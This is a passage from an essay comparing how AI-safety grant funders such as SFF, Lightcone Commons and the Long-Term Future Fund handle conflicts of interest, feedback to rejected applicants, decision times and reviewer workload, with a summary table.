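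SFF can make the same excuse to Tallinn, who can ask his Recommenders anything he likes, but not to the other donors it tries to interest in its list of further opportunities. Publishing the general rule, as Open Philanthropy did, doesn't expose anyone's relationships. SFF has no legal team to review its Recommenders' friendships, but it could ask each Recommender to list their ties before the round.

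### What rejected applicants learn

Like SFF, Lightcone Commons doesn't promise feedback to rejected applicants. SFF explicitly rules it out, while Lightcone Commons doesn't offer any in its announcement or FAQ. Evaluators can share their written evaluations with donors, other evaluators, grantors and observers, but even the widest sharing setting excludes applicants.

Applicants may learn something from an evaluator's published ranking, which can include a project's name and how much of the recommended amount it received. That would be more informative than SFF's silence, but evaluators choose whether to publish, and a ranking could also show other donors that a project did badly.

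A comment under the announcement suggests that SFF could give feedback more cheaply than it might seem. The commenter, who appears to help run SFF's rounds, wrote that SFF asks Recommenders for a note on each proposal they evaluate and for "some amount of positive or negative feedback" to the organization. If they write this before SFF knows which applicants will get money, SFF already has comments on some of the projects it rejects. Somebody would still have to check them for tactless remarks and clues to the writer's identity. (Habryka remembered the request for feedback as something SFF had done "at one point", so the practice may have varied.)

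Funders outside AI safety have found ways to limit the work of giving feedback. Helse Vest, a Norwegian health authority that funds research, promises all unsuccessful applicants general feedback within three weeks of the public decision in its *Guidelines for feedback and complaints procedures*. It accepts appeals about procedural errors but not about academic judgment, and limits them to two pages. Restricting appeals in this way would also address the worry that feedback starts endless arguments.

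Evidence for Action, an American program that funds health research, gives feedback to applicants who advance past the first stage or whom it refers for technical help. Other applicants can contact its office with specific questions. Of these, only the ones who care enough to ask take up staff time, although confident applicants probably ask more often than shy ones.

The easiest way to give feedback is to publish one paragraph for all rejected applicants. *ACX Grants Results 2025* tells its 612 rejected applicants that some good ideas were rejected because the program lacked money, couldn't evaluate them in enough depth or had a different philosophy of grantmaking. Applicants don't learn which reason applied to them, but they do learn that a rejection needn't mean the idea was bad. SFF could publish a similar paragraph with every round.

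### The funders compared

In this table, "planned" marks a funder's own promise or expectation, which may not match applicants' experience. Dashes mark points that the comparison doesn't cover.

| Funder | Time to apply | Time to decide | Conflicts of interest | Feedback after rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFF | No estimate | About five months after an annual deadline (planned); Manifund waited about five in 2024 | Panel voted in 2021; current rule not public | None |
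| Lightcone Commons | "A few minutes" (planned) | Two months after a quarterly deadline (planned) | No stated rule; donors can see rankings | None promised |
| Lightspeed Grants | 1–2 hours (planned) | Up to 60 days (planned) | – | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | – | Median of 29 days, by its own count; some waited longer | Draft rule with recusal and disclosure | – |
| Coefficient Giving | – | – | Legal team decides; summary public | – |
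| Astralis Foundation | Under an hour (planned) | Eight weeks (planned) | – | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 11 weeks from deadline to announcement | – | – |
| ACX Grants | – | – | – | General reasons in a public post |
| Evidence for Action | – | Six to nine weeks for the first stage (planned) | – | Applicants may ask questions |
| Helse Vest | – | – | – | General feedback for everyone |

### How much staff time explains

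Full-time staff account for some of these differences. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a staff member at Open Philanthropy once made a rough guess that each grant took 13 to 75 hours. At that rate, the 115 entries in SFF's list for the 2026 main round would have taken between about 1,500 and 8,600 hours. If SFF had twelve Recommenders that year, as in 2025, and each worked the expected 30 hours, they would have spent 360 hours in total. Even three times that would fall short of the lower figure. SFF can't investigate grants as deeply as a foundation with permanent investigators unless it hires some.

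But 360 hours for 200 applications is still 1.8 hours each. The Centre for Effective Altruism spent about 740 staff hours on a program with 722 applications, or roughly one hour each, and much of that time went into setting the program up. So SFF's Recommenders have only nine minutes per application partly because all of them are asked to look at everything. If two Recommenders read each application in full and the other ten saw only a summary, each of the two could spend up to 50 minutes on it and have time to write a line of feedback. But projects would then have fewer chances to find an unexpected enthusiast, and SFF designed the S-Process to provide those chances.
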